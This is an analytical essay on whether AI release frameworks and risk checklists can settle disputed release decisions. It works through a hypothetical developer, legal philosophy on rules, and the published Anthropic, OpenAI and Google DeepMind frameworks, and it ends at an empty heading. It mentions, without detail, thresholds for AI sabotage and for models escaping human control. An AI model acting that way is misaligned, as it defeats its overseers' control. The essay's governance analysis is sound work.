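# Whether AI safety frameworks and risk checklists can settle contested release decisions

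## What a release framework is and what it would take to settle a dispute

An AI safety framework is a policy in which a company that develops advanced AI models lists the dangerous abilities it tests for, the protections each one requires, and the people who decide on release. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have since written rules about such frameworks. People inside and outside the companies still disagree about particular releases, sometimes after reading the same framework and much the same test results. Whether a framework can settle such a disagreement depends on what it contains and on what counts as settling it.

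### From a threat to a decision

A release decision is the choice of whether to make a model available, to whom and under what conditions. In order of increasing access, a company can keep a model for its own staff, admit a few vetted customers, open the model to the public through a website or programming interface, or publish its weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The company can also delay the release. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of cybersecurity concerns (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

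Publishing the weights is the only release option that a company cannot reverse. A developer that hosts its own model can update the filters, watch how people use it, cut off a customer or shut the system down, so it may be able to correct a wrong decision within a week. Zhang points out that the developer can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights, and that users can copy the model, retrain it and pass it on.

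A safety framework connects a model to the release decision through a series of steps. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, helped develop the idea in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) uses biological weapons as an example. A model might guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory work that today takes an expert. The developer therefore picks a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability at which stronger protection becomes necessary, and tests the model against it. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to meet a safeguard standard that requires it to prevent users from getting help with such weapons and to protect the model's weights from theft. If it cannot prevent users from getting that help, it does not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot protect the weights from theft, it secures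 them as well as it can and builds no further models with such abilities until its security improves.

Zhang identifies three main forms of test: automated question sets, attempts by experts to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model, and trials that compare what people achieve with and without the model's help. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company usually evaluates the model's capabilities before adding safeguards, then analyses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Some companies present this analysis as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. If the residual risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and repeats the analysis, or holds the model back.

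The chain ends with a person or body that has the authority to approve or refuse the release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's comparative rating of AI companies, found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these frameworks sometimes did not make clear who had the authority to decide.

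### How frameworks spread

Anthropic (2023) announced its policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. The company placed its models at level 2. It had not yet defined level 4 but promised to do so before any of its models reached level 3. Only the board could approve changes. Anthropic described the commitments as its "current best guess" and expected to revise them quickly.

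OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. The UK government, which co-hosted the summit, said the frameworks would state when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and that in the most extreme circumstances the companies would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. A companion list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework,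 among them Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China.

Some developers are now legally required to publish a framework. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, obliges large developers to publish one and comply with it, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for one too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, compared state bills and found that the most demanding had failed while more modest ones, close to existing industry practice, had passed. Under the Californian law, developers therefore largely have to follow a text they wrote themselves, so the content of that text matters more than it did when frameworks were voluntary.

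### Thresholds, checklists and lists of factors

Three kinds of instrument guide release decisions, and real documents often mix them. One is the threshold framework, a set of if-then rules. If a model has a given ability, the company applies a given safeguard or does not release the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways developers use thresholds. Some treat a threshold as a tripwire, where crossing it leads to "do not release" or "stop development". Others arrange thresholds as a ladder, where crossing each one adds further safeguards.

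A dangerous capability is only a proxy for risk, since the harm also depends on who wants to cause it and how well society can defend itself. Other industries often limit the risk directly. Under US aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider such risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but they think current estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to determine a decision. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds only to "inform" decisions. A threshold determines a decision when it is the sole basis of a strict rule, and it informs a decision when it is one consideration among several. Because the same threshold can be used either way, readers need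 to know which use a framework intends.

A checklist is a list of questions or steps to go through before a decision, with no rule for combining the answers. The AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute, is partly a checklist. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation has to specify why it is building a system, what the system requires, who has a stake in it and which features of the setting will matter. This helps a company avoid overlooking something, but a company that answers every question honestly is still free to release the system or hold it back.

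Lists of factors also require the decision-maker to weigh items against each other, such as expected benefits, possible harms and the cost of more safeguards. Formal methods exist for this. In the simplest version of multi-criteria decision analysis, the analyst scores each option on every criterion, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Two people who agree on every score can still rank the options in opposite orders because they chose different weights. A list works as a rule if the document fixes the weights beforehand, but otherwise it only identifies what the decision-maker should consider. Ziosi and colleagues judge these methods largely untested for advanced AI, where many of the harms are hard to measure.

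British nuclear regulation combines risk thresholds with weighing costs against benefits. Koessler and colleagues report that a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Many industries with two such limits require operators whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The limits settle cases above the upper one and below the lower one, but somebody has to judge what is disproportionate in the hundredfold range between them.

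### What it means to settle a dispute

"Settle" has three meanings that are easy to confuse. A framework is determinate if competent people who apply it to the same facts must reach the same decision. It is binding if someone can hold the company to that decision when the company would prefer another. It is accepted if those who argued for the opposite outcome treat the matter as closed.

Determinacy, binding force and acceptance can each occur without the others. A clear rule that the chief executive may waive is determinate but not binding. A vague rule can bind a company if a regulator has the power to decide what it means. People may accept a decision because they all trust the committee that made it, even if the text doesn't settle the question.

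The case for frameworks draws on all three. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that without thresholds set in advance, decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc and trade-offs harder to weigh. Koessler and colleagues add that a limit fixed beforehand makes it harder for a company to persuade itself that whatever risk it found was acceptable. On acceptance, METR argued in 2023 that people who fear catastrophe and people who think the worry premature cannot agree on how dangerous the next model will be, but they might agree now on which observations would justify stopping. METR made this conditional on the evaluations being sufficiently accurate.

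Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide, or to tell whether it has done what it promised. The difficulty of predicting decisions is evidence that the frameworks don't determine them, while the difficulty of checking compliance bears on whether anyone can hold a company to its framework. The study covers only what companies wrote, and a company may well act more carefully than its framework requires.

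### One release, four disputes

A framework or checklist can fail to settle a release dispute for four reasons: its wording is unclear, the evidence is uncertain, its aims conflict and it doesn't rank them, or the decision-maker is free to depart from it. A single hypothetical release can illustrate all four.

Suppose a developer called Tarn has a framework that forbids releasing a model that gives novices significant help in making a known biological weapon, unless safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The chief executive decides whether to release a model. Tarn runs a trial in which thirty novices write laboratory plans for a harmless stand-in organism. Five of the fifteen with the model produce a workable plan, compared with two of the fifteen with only a search engine.

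Tarn's head of biosecurity says that the model gives significant help because it more than doubled the success rate. The head of product replies that the help is slight because two thirds of the novices failed even with the model. Both accept the figures, and a trial with three thousand novices and the same proportions would not settle the dispute, because they disagree about what "significant" means. The problem is unclear wording, and a definition would fix it. Such words are common in real frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The companies often used terms like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

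Now suppose that Tarn had defined help as significant if it at least doubles the share of novices who succeed. That definition is clear, and the observed share was two and a half times as high with the model, but the trial was small. If the model made no difference, chance alone would still put five or more of the seven successes in the group with the model about one time in five. The head of product can reasonably say that nobody has shown a doubling, and the head of biosecurity can reasonably reply that nobody has ruled one out. Because the dispute is now about uncertain evidence, a larger trial might help, but a better definition would not. Tarn could also have adopted a rule of precaution, under which it treats a model as having crossed a threshold whenever tests cannot rule that out. Several developers announced in 2025 that they could not rule it out for new models, according to the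 *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Such a rule decides some cases, but in others people would still disagree about how much testing is enough to rule out a crossing.

Suppose next that everyone agrees the model is over the threshold. Tarn has a strict filter that stops nearly all dangerous requests but also blocks one in ten ordinary questions from vaccine laboratories, and a looser filter that lets the laboratories work but misses more dangerous requests. The framework names two aims, preventing serious harm and giving scientists broad access, and does not rank them. More data on the filters will show more precisely what each one blocks and misses, but Tarn will still have to decide how to weigh the two aims. Ranking them would settle the choice, but if preventing harm had absolute priority, Tarn would have to keep the strict filter even if the added protection were tiny. Koessler and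 colleagues treat such trade-offs, between harms and benefits and over the cost of safeguards, as unavoidable for anyone who sets an acceptable level of risk.

Finally, suppose the definition is precise, the trial is large and the aims are ranked, so that the framework requires Tarn to wait. A competitor has just released a similar model, and a clause in Tarn's framework lets the chief executive go ahead in that situation, which she does. The framework's requirement was clear, but the company was free to depart from it. METR proposed a clause of this type in 2023 because it was concerned that careful developers would slow down while careless ones pressed on. Under METR's version, the developer must first have exhausted other ways of preventing the danger, and must be open with its staff, its board and the state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its scaling is no longer safe.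 These conditions at least make a departure visible. Stelling and colleagues found looser phrases, such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", attached to significant actions in most frameworks. Such phrases leave outsiders unable to tell whether a company has departed from its framework.

Repairing all four faults would make Tarn's framework give a definite answer and close off the escape route, though it would bind Tarn only if somebody could enforce it. Even then, people might not accept the decision. A virologist outside the company may think that a doubling is far too lax a limit, and that Tarn should not have chosen it because Tarn profits from the release. She can agree that Tarn applied its framework correctly and still object to the release. Koessler and colleagues would give her some support on who should choose the limit, since they regard regulators as ultimately the most legitimate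 actors to decide how much risk is acceptable.

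## Arguments that criteria cannot apply themselves, and the replies

Several philosophers and lawyers have given reasons to doubt that any wording can make an unclear term fully clear, even a definition that seems as complete as Tarn's, which defines significant help as a doubling of the novices' success rate. Their arguments prove different things, and some raise almost no problem for a well-drafted framework.

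### The regress of rules

The oldest argument comes from Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Kant defined judgement as "the capacity to subsume under rules" (in the translation used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology*), which means telling whether a particular thing falls under a given rule. Because a rule is general, somebody has to decide whether a particular case falls under it. A second rule for making that decision would also be general, so it would raise the same problem, as would a third. If people apply rules at all, then at some point they must recognise an instance without consulting another rule. Kant called this a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach, and he remarked that a doctor or a judge may know excellent rules and still apply them badly.

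Tarn would run into the regress as soon as it marked the novices' laboratory plans. It could tell its markers that a workable plan contains eight specified steps in the right order, but a marker would still have to decide whether a clumsy sentence about temperature counts as step four. If Tarn added guidance on clumsy sentences, she would have to decide whether the guidance applied to this one.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains a more radical version. A teacher asks a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does well up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists he is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain again, but the pupil can misread each new explanation too. It then seems that no rule determines what anyone should do, since any action can be made to fit the rule under some interpretation. Wittgenstein rejected that conclusion. He thought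 the puzzle showed that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that this grasp shows in what people who share a practice call following or breaking the rule.

The regress shows that applying a rule always takes judgement, but not that competent people will judge differently. If they judge alike, the criterion is determinate. Chess players need judgement, in Kant's sense, to see that a king is in check, and they don't argue about it. If two of Tarn's markers work separately and sort 98 of 100 plans the same way, the marking scheme is determinate for nearly every practical purpose. The regress applies equally to rules that nobody disputes, so it cannot explain why people disagree about a release.

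How people apply a written rule depends largely on shared practice, which can vary between groups. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recalls that umpires in baseball's American and National Leagues used to apply different strike zones under the same rule book. Each league still had a determinate rule, because its umpires were not free to use the other league's strike zone. AI companies have had frameworks only since 2023, and staff at two companies may well have learned to read the same word differently.

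Philosophers known as particularists go further than Kant and deny that moral judgement depends on principles at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out a standard reply. If good judges reliably tell right from wrong, and do so without any mysterious faculty, they must have at least implicit knowledge of regularities that connect the ordinary features of actions with their moral ones. Even if they do, it doesn't follow that anyone can write the regularities down. A head of biosecurity who has reviewed forty models may recognise a dangerous one and still be unable to give her colleagues a rule they could apply without her. Kant thought that examples sharpen judgement, which suggests the modest remedy of adding a record of past decisions, and the reasons for them, to the framework. A newcomer would then have more to go on than the wording alone.

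### Vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) offered an explanation of why people agree about some cases under a rule and disagree about others. His example was a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is less clear whether it forbids a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that people can communicate only if general words have standard instances that raise no doubts. Around this "core of settled meaning" lies what he called a penumbra of cases that share some features with the standard instance and lack others, and human invention keeps producing more of them. Logic cannot classify these cases, because a judge can apply it only after deciding whether a bicycle is a vehicle. Somebody has to choose, and Hart thought that a rational choice would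 consider the rule's social purposes. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this uncertainty the "open texture" of rules.

Hart also described a bad way of avoiding the choice. A judge takes the features of an ordinary vehicle, which runs on land, carries a person and propels itself, and treats them as the definition in every context. He then has to ban an electric toy car and allow bicycles. Someone drafting a capability threshold can make the same mistake by listing the features of last year's most worrying model.

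Unclear wording comes in several forms, and Schauer warns against confusing them. A rule that drivers must use their lights after dark is clear at noon and at midnight but unclear at dusk. A phrase can also be unclear in almost every case, as when Montana required only that drivers go at a "reasonable" and "prudent" speed, a rule that a court struck down in 1998. And a word that has always been precise can fail in a case that nobody foresaw. J. L. Austin's example was a bird that passes every known test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann, from whom Hart took the phrase "open texture", had used it only for this last possibility, which can never be ruled out.

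Drafters can make a threshold more precise by adding a number or defining a phrase like "significant help", but they cannot foresee every case. Suppose that Tarn's threshold concerns what its model can do for a novice. Tarn's model passes, and so does a competitor's under a similar rule, but novices who connect the two get serious help with a weapon. The rules don't settle whether either model is over its threshold, because the drafters never considered models used together.

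Lon Fuller of Harvard objected in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) that Hart had misdescribed even the easy cases. He asked about local patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller doubted that anyone could tell whether the rule covers it without asking what the rule is for. He thought an ordinary car was an easy case only because excluding it serves any purpose the rule might have, such as quiet or safety. His second example was a rule against sleeping in a railway station. One man sits upright, snoring, while he waits for a delayed train. Another has settled down with a blanket and pillow but hasn't yet fallen asleep. Only the first has slept, but a judge who understands the rule might fine the second.

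Schauer replies that the truck is puzzling only because everybody knows it is a vehicle. Nobody would cite the rule against a memorial bed of poppies. So words do carry meaning apart from the purpose behind them, and Fuller found a conflict between a clear rule and a sensible result. Hart later conceded that a legal system may use purpose rather than wording to define a rule's core, so the choice between them is up to each system.

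A rule's wording and purpose can easily conflict over a release. Suppose Tarn's rule forbids the release of any model over the threshold, and its staff propose to let four vaccine laboratories use such a model on Tarn's own computers, with an employee watching every session. A literal reader rejects the proposal because admitting vetted customers is a form of release. A reader who goes by the rule's purpose accepts it because no weapon maker gets access to the model. Both readers are competent, they agree on the facts, and neither finds the wording vague. Tarn could prevent this dispute by redrafting the rule to state whether its wording or its purpose prevails.

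Hart's main target was the legal realists, a group of American lawyers who, he thought, had generalised from hard cases to all cases. One of them, Karl Llewellyn, admitted that court cases are to ordinary disputes what sleeping sickness is to normal life. Critics of safety frameworks also risk generalising from hard cases, because few people write about a model that stayed well below every threshold and was released on schedule, even though the framework may have completely settled that decision.

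### Rules that decide, at a price

A decision-maker can follow a rule even when it does not give a sensible result, and Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) builds a general theory of rules on this possibility. A rule begins as a generalisation that serves some justification. A drinking age of 21, for instance, serves to keep alcohol from people who cannot handle it. But it also stops responsible 20-year-olds, and it allows some people over 21 to drink who cannot do so responsibly, as the philosopher Judith Wagner DeCew notes in a review of the book. Officials who reconsidered the rule every time it gave the wrong result would be applying the justification and would not need the rule. In Schauer's account, a generalisation works as a rule when it is "entrenched", meaning that officials follow it even where they can see that it gives the wrong result.

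Schauer treats rules as devices for allocating power among decision-makers, which gives a reason to follow a rule even when it leads to a known mistake. A rule that a police officer may not revise protects the public from her bad judgement, though it also stops her from using her good judgement. *The Deceptive Nature of Rules*, a law review article, distinguishes a "serious" rule, which pre-empts further thought about how to act, from a rule of thumb, which is only advice. Advice does little to restrain a person who is confident and wrong. A chief executive with a finished product and impatient investors is at risk of being both, and Koessler and colleagues had the same worry when they argued for limits fixed in advance.

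This is a good answer to the claim that general criteria can never decide a hard case. They can if people accept some bad decisions, though those decisions may be frequent or serious if the generalisation fits the danger poorly.

Law and economics scholarship analyzes the same choice in terms of cost. According to Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, while a court gives a standard such as "reasonable speed" its content afterwards. Rules cost more to write, and standards cost more to predict and apply, so a rule tends to cost less overall when the same situation recurs often. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) separates timing from precision. A legislature may set a simple or a detailed test in advance, and a court may arrive at either afterwards.

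Releases of advanced models fit this analysis awkwardly. They are few and each model differs from the last, which favours a standard. But someone has to decide later what a standard requires, and once a company has published a model's weights, no ruling can retrieve them. The case for a rule made in advance is therefore stronger for published weights than for a model that the company hosts and can withdraw.

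### Principles as a list of headings

Medical ethicists have long argued about whether general principles give answers. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* rests on four principles: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. In "A Critique of Principlism" (1990), K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert argued that these principles work as checklists, which list issues worth remembering but do not determine what a doctor should do.

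Clouser and Gert started with the role of a principle in a unified moral theory. John Stuart Mill's principle of utility, for example, sums up his whole theory and directs a person to whichever action produces the most happiness. The four principles have no such theory behind them, a point Clouser repeated in *Common Morality as an Alternative to Principlism* (1995). The principle of justice, for instance, covers several rival accounts of fair distribution, so a doctor who consults it learns only that she should think about distribution. When two of the principles conflict, there is no ranking between them, and she has to decide on other grounds. Clouser and Gert thought this misleading as well as unhelpful, because she may believe a principle guided her when she relied on her own view.

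The charge applies to any framework that lists aims without ranking them, as Tarn's did with its two filters, one strict and one loose, but not to a threshold with a defined test and a fixed consequence. A unified theory doesn't guarantee agreement either, since two followers of Mill can accept his principle and predict different consequences. Gert's own alternative was a system of moral rules with a procedure for deciding when someone may break one. He accepted that impartial people using it would sometimes disagree because they rank harms differently.

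Annoni (2026), in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*, holds that no critics did more to shape the four-principles approach than Gert, Clouser and their colleague Charles Culver. In one response to them, *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms*, Beauchamp accepted the need for judgement but denied that it is a defect. He wrote that law and every other discipline with conflicting principles has the same need, and that principles limit judgement without removing discretion. He and Childress call the process balancing and set conditions on it. A person who overrides one principle for another must have good reasons, a realistic prospect of success and no morally better alternative, and must infringe the overridden principle as little as possible.

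These conditions do exclude some choices. They would rule out Tarn's strict filter, which blocks one ordinary question in ten, if a third filter stopped as many dangerous requests but blocked only one ordinary question in fifty. However, they permit both the strict filter and the loose one, because each gives up something that the other protects. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* considers the view that nobody can reduce ethics to a code, and observes that this view does not obviously refute theories with several non-absolute principles. That is fair, but partly because such theories are meant to provide less than a decision procedure.

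Henry Richardson (1990), in *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems*, argued that two norms that conflict in general terms may stop conflicting once someone makes them more exact by adding who, what, when, how and to whom. The more exact norm must cover only cases that the original covered and remain recognisable as a version of it. Richardson called this specification and tested each result by its coherence with everything else a person accepts on reflection. Specification replaces unstated weighing with a stated norm that others can read and criticise. But it doesn't guarantee a single answer, because two people can specify the same norm in incompatible ways and each have a coherent view.

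### One prohibition in three steps

Suppose Tarn starts again with only the rule "do not release a model that gives significant help to weapon makers." Nobody can tell from this wording whether Tarn may release a model that explains rifle maintenance.

Tarn first specifies that the norm covers helping people without laboratory training make any biological agent on a published list. That settles the rifle question and excludes help to experts. It also allows a model that helps a trained microbiologist complete the one step she could not manage, and a model that helps a novice make a dangerous agent missing from the list.

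Tarn next specifies how much a model must help, and again chooses a doubling of the novices' success rate. People who know the success rates with and without a model must now agree on how to classify it. But the rule bans a model that raises success from one novice in a thousand to two, which is only one more success per thousand. It allows a model that raises success from 400 in a thousand to 700, which is 300 more, because 700 is less than twice 400. Tarn could extend the ban to any model that adds a hundred successes per thousand. That would ban the second model but still allow one that raises success from 400 to 499.

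Nobody knows the true success rates in practice, so Tarn's third step is a precautionary rule with a fixed standard of proof. A trial with 150 novices in each group must rule out a doubling of the success rate at the usual 95% confidence level, and nobody may grant an exception. Every trial result now leads to a decision. Suppose 30 novices succeed without the model and 36 succeed with it. The estimated increase is a fifth, and the upper end of the margin of error is about 1.8 times the rate without the model, so Tarn releases the model. Now suppose the task is harder and six novices succeed in each group. The trial shows no difference, but with so few successes the margin of error extends to about three times the rate without the model, so Tarn has to withhold the model.

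Strictly speaking, Tarn has now gone beyond specification, because its rule can forbid a model that gives no help at all. Tarn could add an exception for releases whose benefits clearly outweigh their risks, such as when a vaccine laboratory needs the model during an outbreak, but people would then disagree about what counts as "clearly". Each step in the example replaces an argument about what the text means with a known kind of mistake, and Tarn has to decide which mistakes it can tolerate.

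### Values without a common scale

The two filters also raise the possibility that there is no correct way to weigh protection against access, in which case a better text could not state one. Joseph Raz made this idea precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports that he calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equal in value. His example is a person who could succeed equally as a lawyer or as a clarinettist.

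*The Hardness of the Practical Might* (Tenenbaum 2024) sets out the small improvement argument, the usual way to show that such options are not simply tied. If two options were exactly equal, any improvement to one would make it the better choice. Suppose that Tarn's engineers improve the strict filter so that it blocks 99 ordinary questions in a thousand instead of 100. Someone who could not choose between the filters before is unlikely to think this settles the choice. So the filters were not equal, even though she judged neither to be better.

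Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, replies that the options in hard choices can be compared. She argues that a justified choice depends on how the options compare in what matters, and that if they were incomparable, people who agonise over hard choices would be deeply mistaken about what they are doing. She holds that such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. A more sceptical reply is that one option is better and the chooser doesn't know which. The small improvement argument does not exclude this, since a person who is merely unsure would also not change her mind over one question in a thousand.

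The difference between Raz and Chang matters less for a release decision than it does in philosophy. Whether the filters are incomparable or on a par, correct reasoning from Tarn's aims permits choosing either one. Tarn can still make its framework determinate by stipulating that protection takes priority or by fixing weights. But it cannot show a scientist who cares more about access that she has made an error. Incommensurability is therefore less of an obstacle to writing a determinate rule than to getting people to accept the resulting decision.

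People sometimes agree on a decision without agreeing on values, and Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, thinks that law depends on this. Parties to a legal dispute often agree on a result and a narrow reason for it without resolving the fundamental questions. When they disagree about an abstraction, they look for agreement on something more specific. An enthusiast for open science and a pessimist about catastrophe could both support a three-month trial of Tarn's model in four laboratories, for different reasons. METR hoped in 2023 that such people might similarly agree on which observations would justify stopping.

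*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) describes two kinds of agreement. People can agree on a particular decision, or they can agree on an abstract phrase such as "freedom of speech", which makes it possible to write a constitution among people who disagree. A promise to prevent "severe" harm resembles the second kind, because everyone can sign it and the argument resumes when a case arises. Agreement on the particular decision would end the argument, but a contested release is by definition one where people have not yet reached it.

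### The comparison with medicine

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had issued ethical principles for AI, and these had come to resemble the four principles of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) doubted that they would work as well as they had in medicine, because AI development lacked four things that medicine has: a shared aim (the patient's health) and duties to the patient; a long professional history with settled norms; tested methods for turning principles into practice; and laws and professional bodies that hold doctors to account. Without these, Mittelstadt thought, agreement on principles could conceal deep political and moral disagreement.

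His argument concerns the setting in which people use a text, so better wording would not answer it. Part of it has weakened since. He was writing about broad principles such as fairness, and a safety framework that names a capability, a test and a consequence is an attempt to fill the third gap, the lack of a method for putting principles into practice. Legislators in California and the European Union have begun to fill the fourth. The first gap has not closed in the same way. A doctor and a nurse who disagree about a treatment both answer to the patient, but Tarn's head of product and its head of biosecurity have no such person in common. The people a weapon would kill are not Tarn's customers.

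The comparison also overstates what principles achieve in medicine. If Clouser and Gert are right, the four principles do not settle hard cases even there. Doctors who cannot agree on withdrawing treatment can turn to ethics committees, past cases and, in the end, courts, and these may be what settles the matter.

### What drafting can close

Better drafting could settle many disputes that look philosophical. A company can specify who counts as a novice, what it compares the model with, who bears the burden of proof when a trial is inconclusive, whether a supervised pilot counts as a release, and which aim takes priority when two conflict. None of the arguments shows that competent people would still disagree about what rules this specific require in ordinary cases. A company that leaves "significant" undefined has postponed a decision, though it may have a respectable reason, since every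 definition in Tarn's example produced some result that its drafters would regret.

Other cases stay unresolved however the criteria are worded. When a model is dangerous in a way the drafters did not imagine, somebody has to extend the text to it, and two sensible people may extend it differently. When a clear rule gives a result that everyone involved thinks is wrong, they have to decide whether to follow it. Adding a rule that forbids exceptions does not settle this, because they can also question whether to follow that rule. If Tarn ranks protection above access, its staff can use that ranking to choose a filter, but the ranking gives a scientist who would have ranked them the other way no reason to think Tarn is right.

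## What the published frameworks fix and what they leave to the company

Three frameworks from real companies settle some of the points that Tarn left open, such as who counts as a novice and what to compare the model with, but leave others to whoever applies the text. They are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026; version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April 2026; and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI's text is the oldest, and the company has announced a replacement. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the decision came after OpenAI's Astra model neared the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold.

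### Domains and thresholds

All three companies state in advance which dangers they test for. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Google DeepMind also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, large-scale manipulation, and models that might escape human control. Anthropic has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. It therefore takes no judgement to see that a model dangerous only because it could break into computers might cross a threshold at OpenAI or Google DeepMind but could not cross one at Anthropic.

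In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit Californian and European law. The new framework has risk tiers for manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the older *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach.

The three companies define their main threshold for biological weapons as follows. Google DeepMind's version also covers nuclear and radiological weapons.

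| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| How much help | Enough to "significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Uplift" that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
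| With what | Making or obtaining, and using, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Attacks in the company's reference scenarios |
| Compared with what | Not stated for this threshold | The tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |

Because OpenAI fixed its baseline at 2021 (last row), a product manager cannot argue that a model is below the threshold merely because rival chatbots already give the same help. From OpenAI's wording in the second row, Tarn's staff would know that their first trial had tested the right kind of people, but they would still disagree about whether three extra successes among fifteen novices were "meaningful". The Frontier Model Forum accepts that deciding whether uplift is "significant" requires judgement.

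Drafters can narrow vague terms with examples. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a model that could stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic explains in footnotes that the number might be in the hundreds and that the harm would be comparable to Covid-19 or worse. Hart called such examples standard instances. Under them, a model that replaces one of 300 specialists is a clear case, while one that replaces one of 5,000 is open to argument. OpenAI went further with one term by defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and declines to adopt any statutory definition.

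The most quantitative thresholds concern automated AI research. A model reaches OpenAI's highest level if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. One of Anthropic's two tests is whether AI progress has doubled in speed. For example, if a company triples both its computing power and what it gets out of each unit in a normal year, its effective scale grows ninefold. To meet Anthropic's test, its effective scale would have to grow roughly 81-fold in one year, which would normally take two.

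Anthropic revised even this definition in April 2026 and again in July, after staff asked about a case where progress was steady or slowing but still dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. The company decided that this would not count, and said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The numbers also measure only the speed of progress, so someone must still judge whether it is "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, since hiring more people or buying more chips could also have contributed.

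### Tests without a pass mark

None of the three companies publishes the test score at which a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic came closer in its 2023 policy, which required testers to use 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities and to keep a sixfold safety buffer. In October 2024 it replaced these figures with general requirements, such as matching the effort a real adversary would make. It also stopped naming its evaluations in advance and asked instead for an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. That change left the method unspecified but put the burden of proof on those who wanted to release the model.

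Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" a little below its critical levels. When a model crosses one, the company must analyse how close the model is to the critical level and write a response plan. The plan will usually add safeguards, but if the company judges that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level still distant, it may move the alert threshold instead. This can be reasonable, because the original threshold may have been too low. However, two people could accept the same test results and disagree about whether to add safeguards or move the threshold, and either response would comply with the framework.

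### Minimum safeguards

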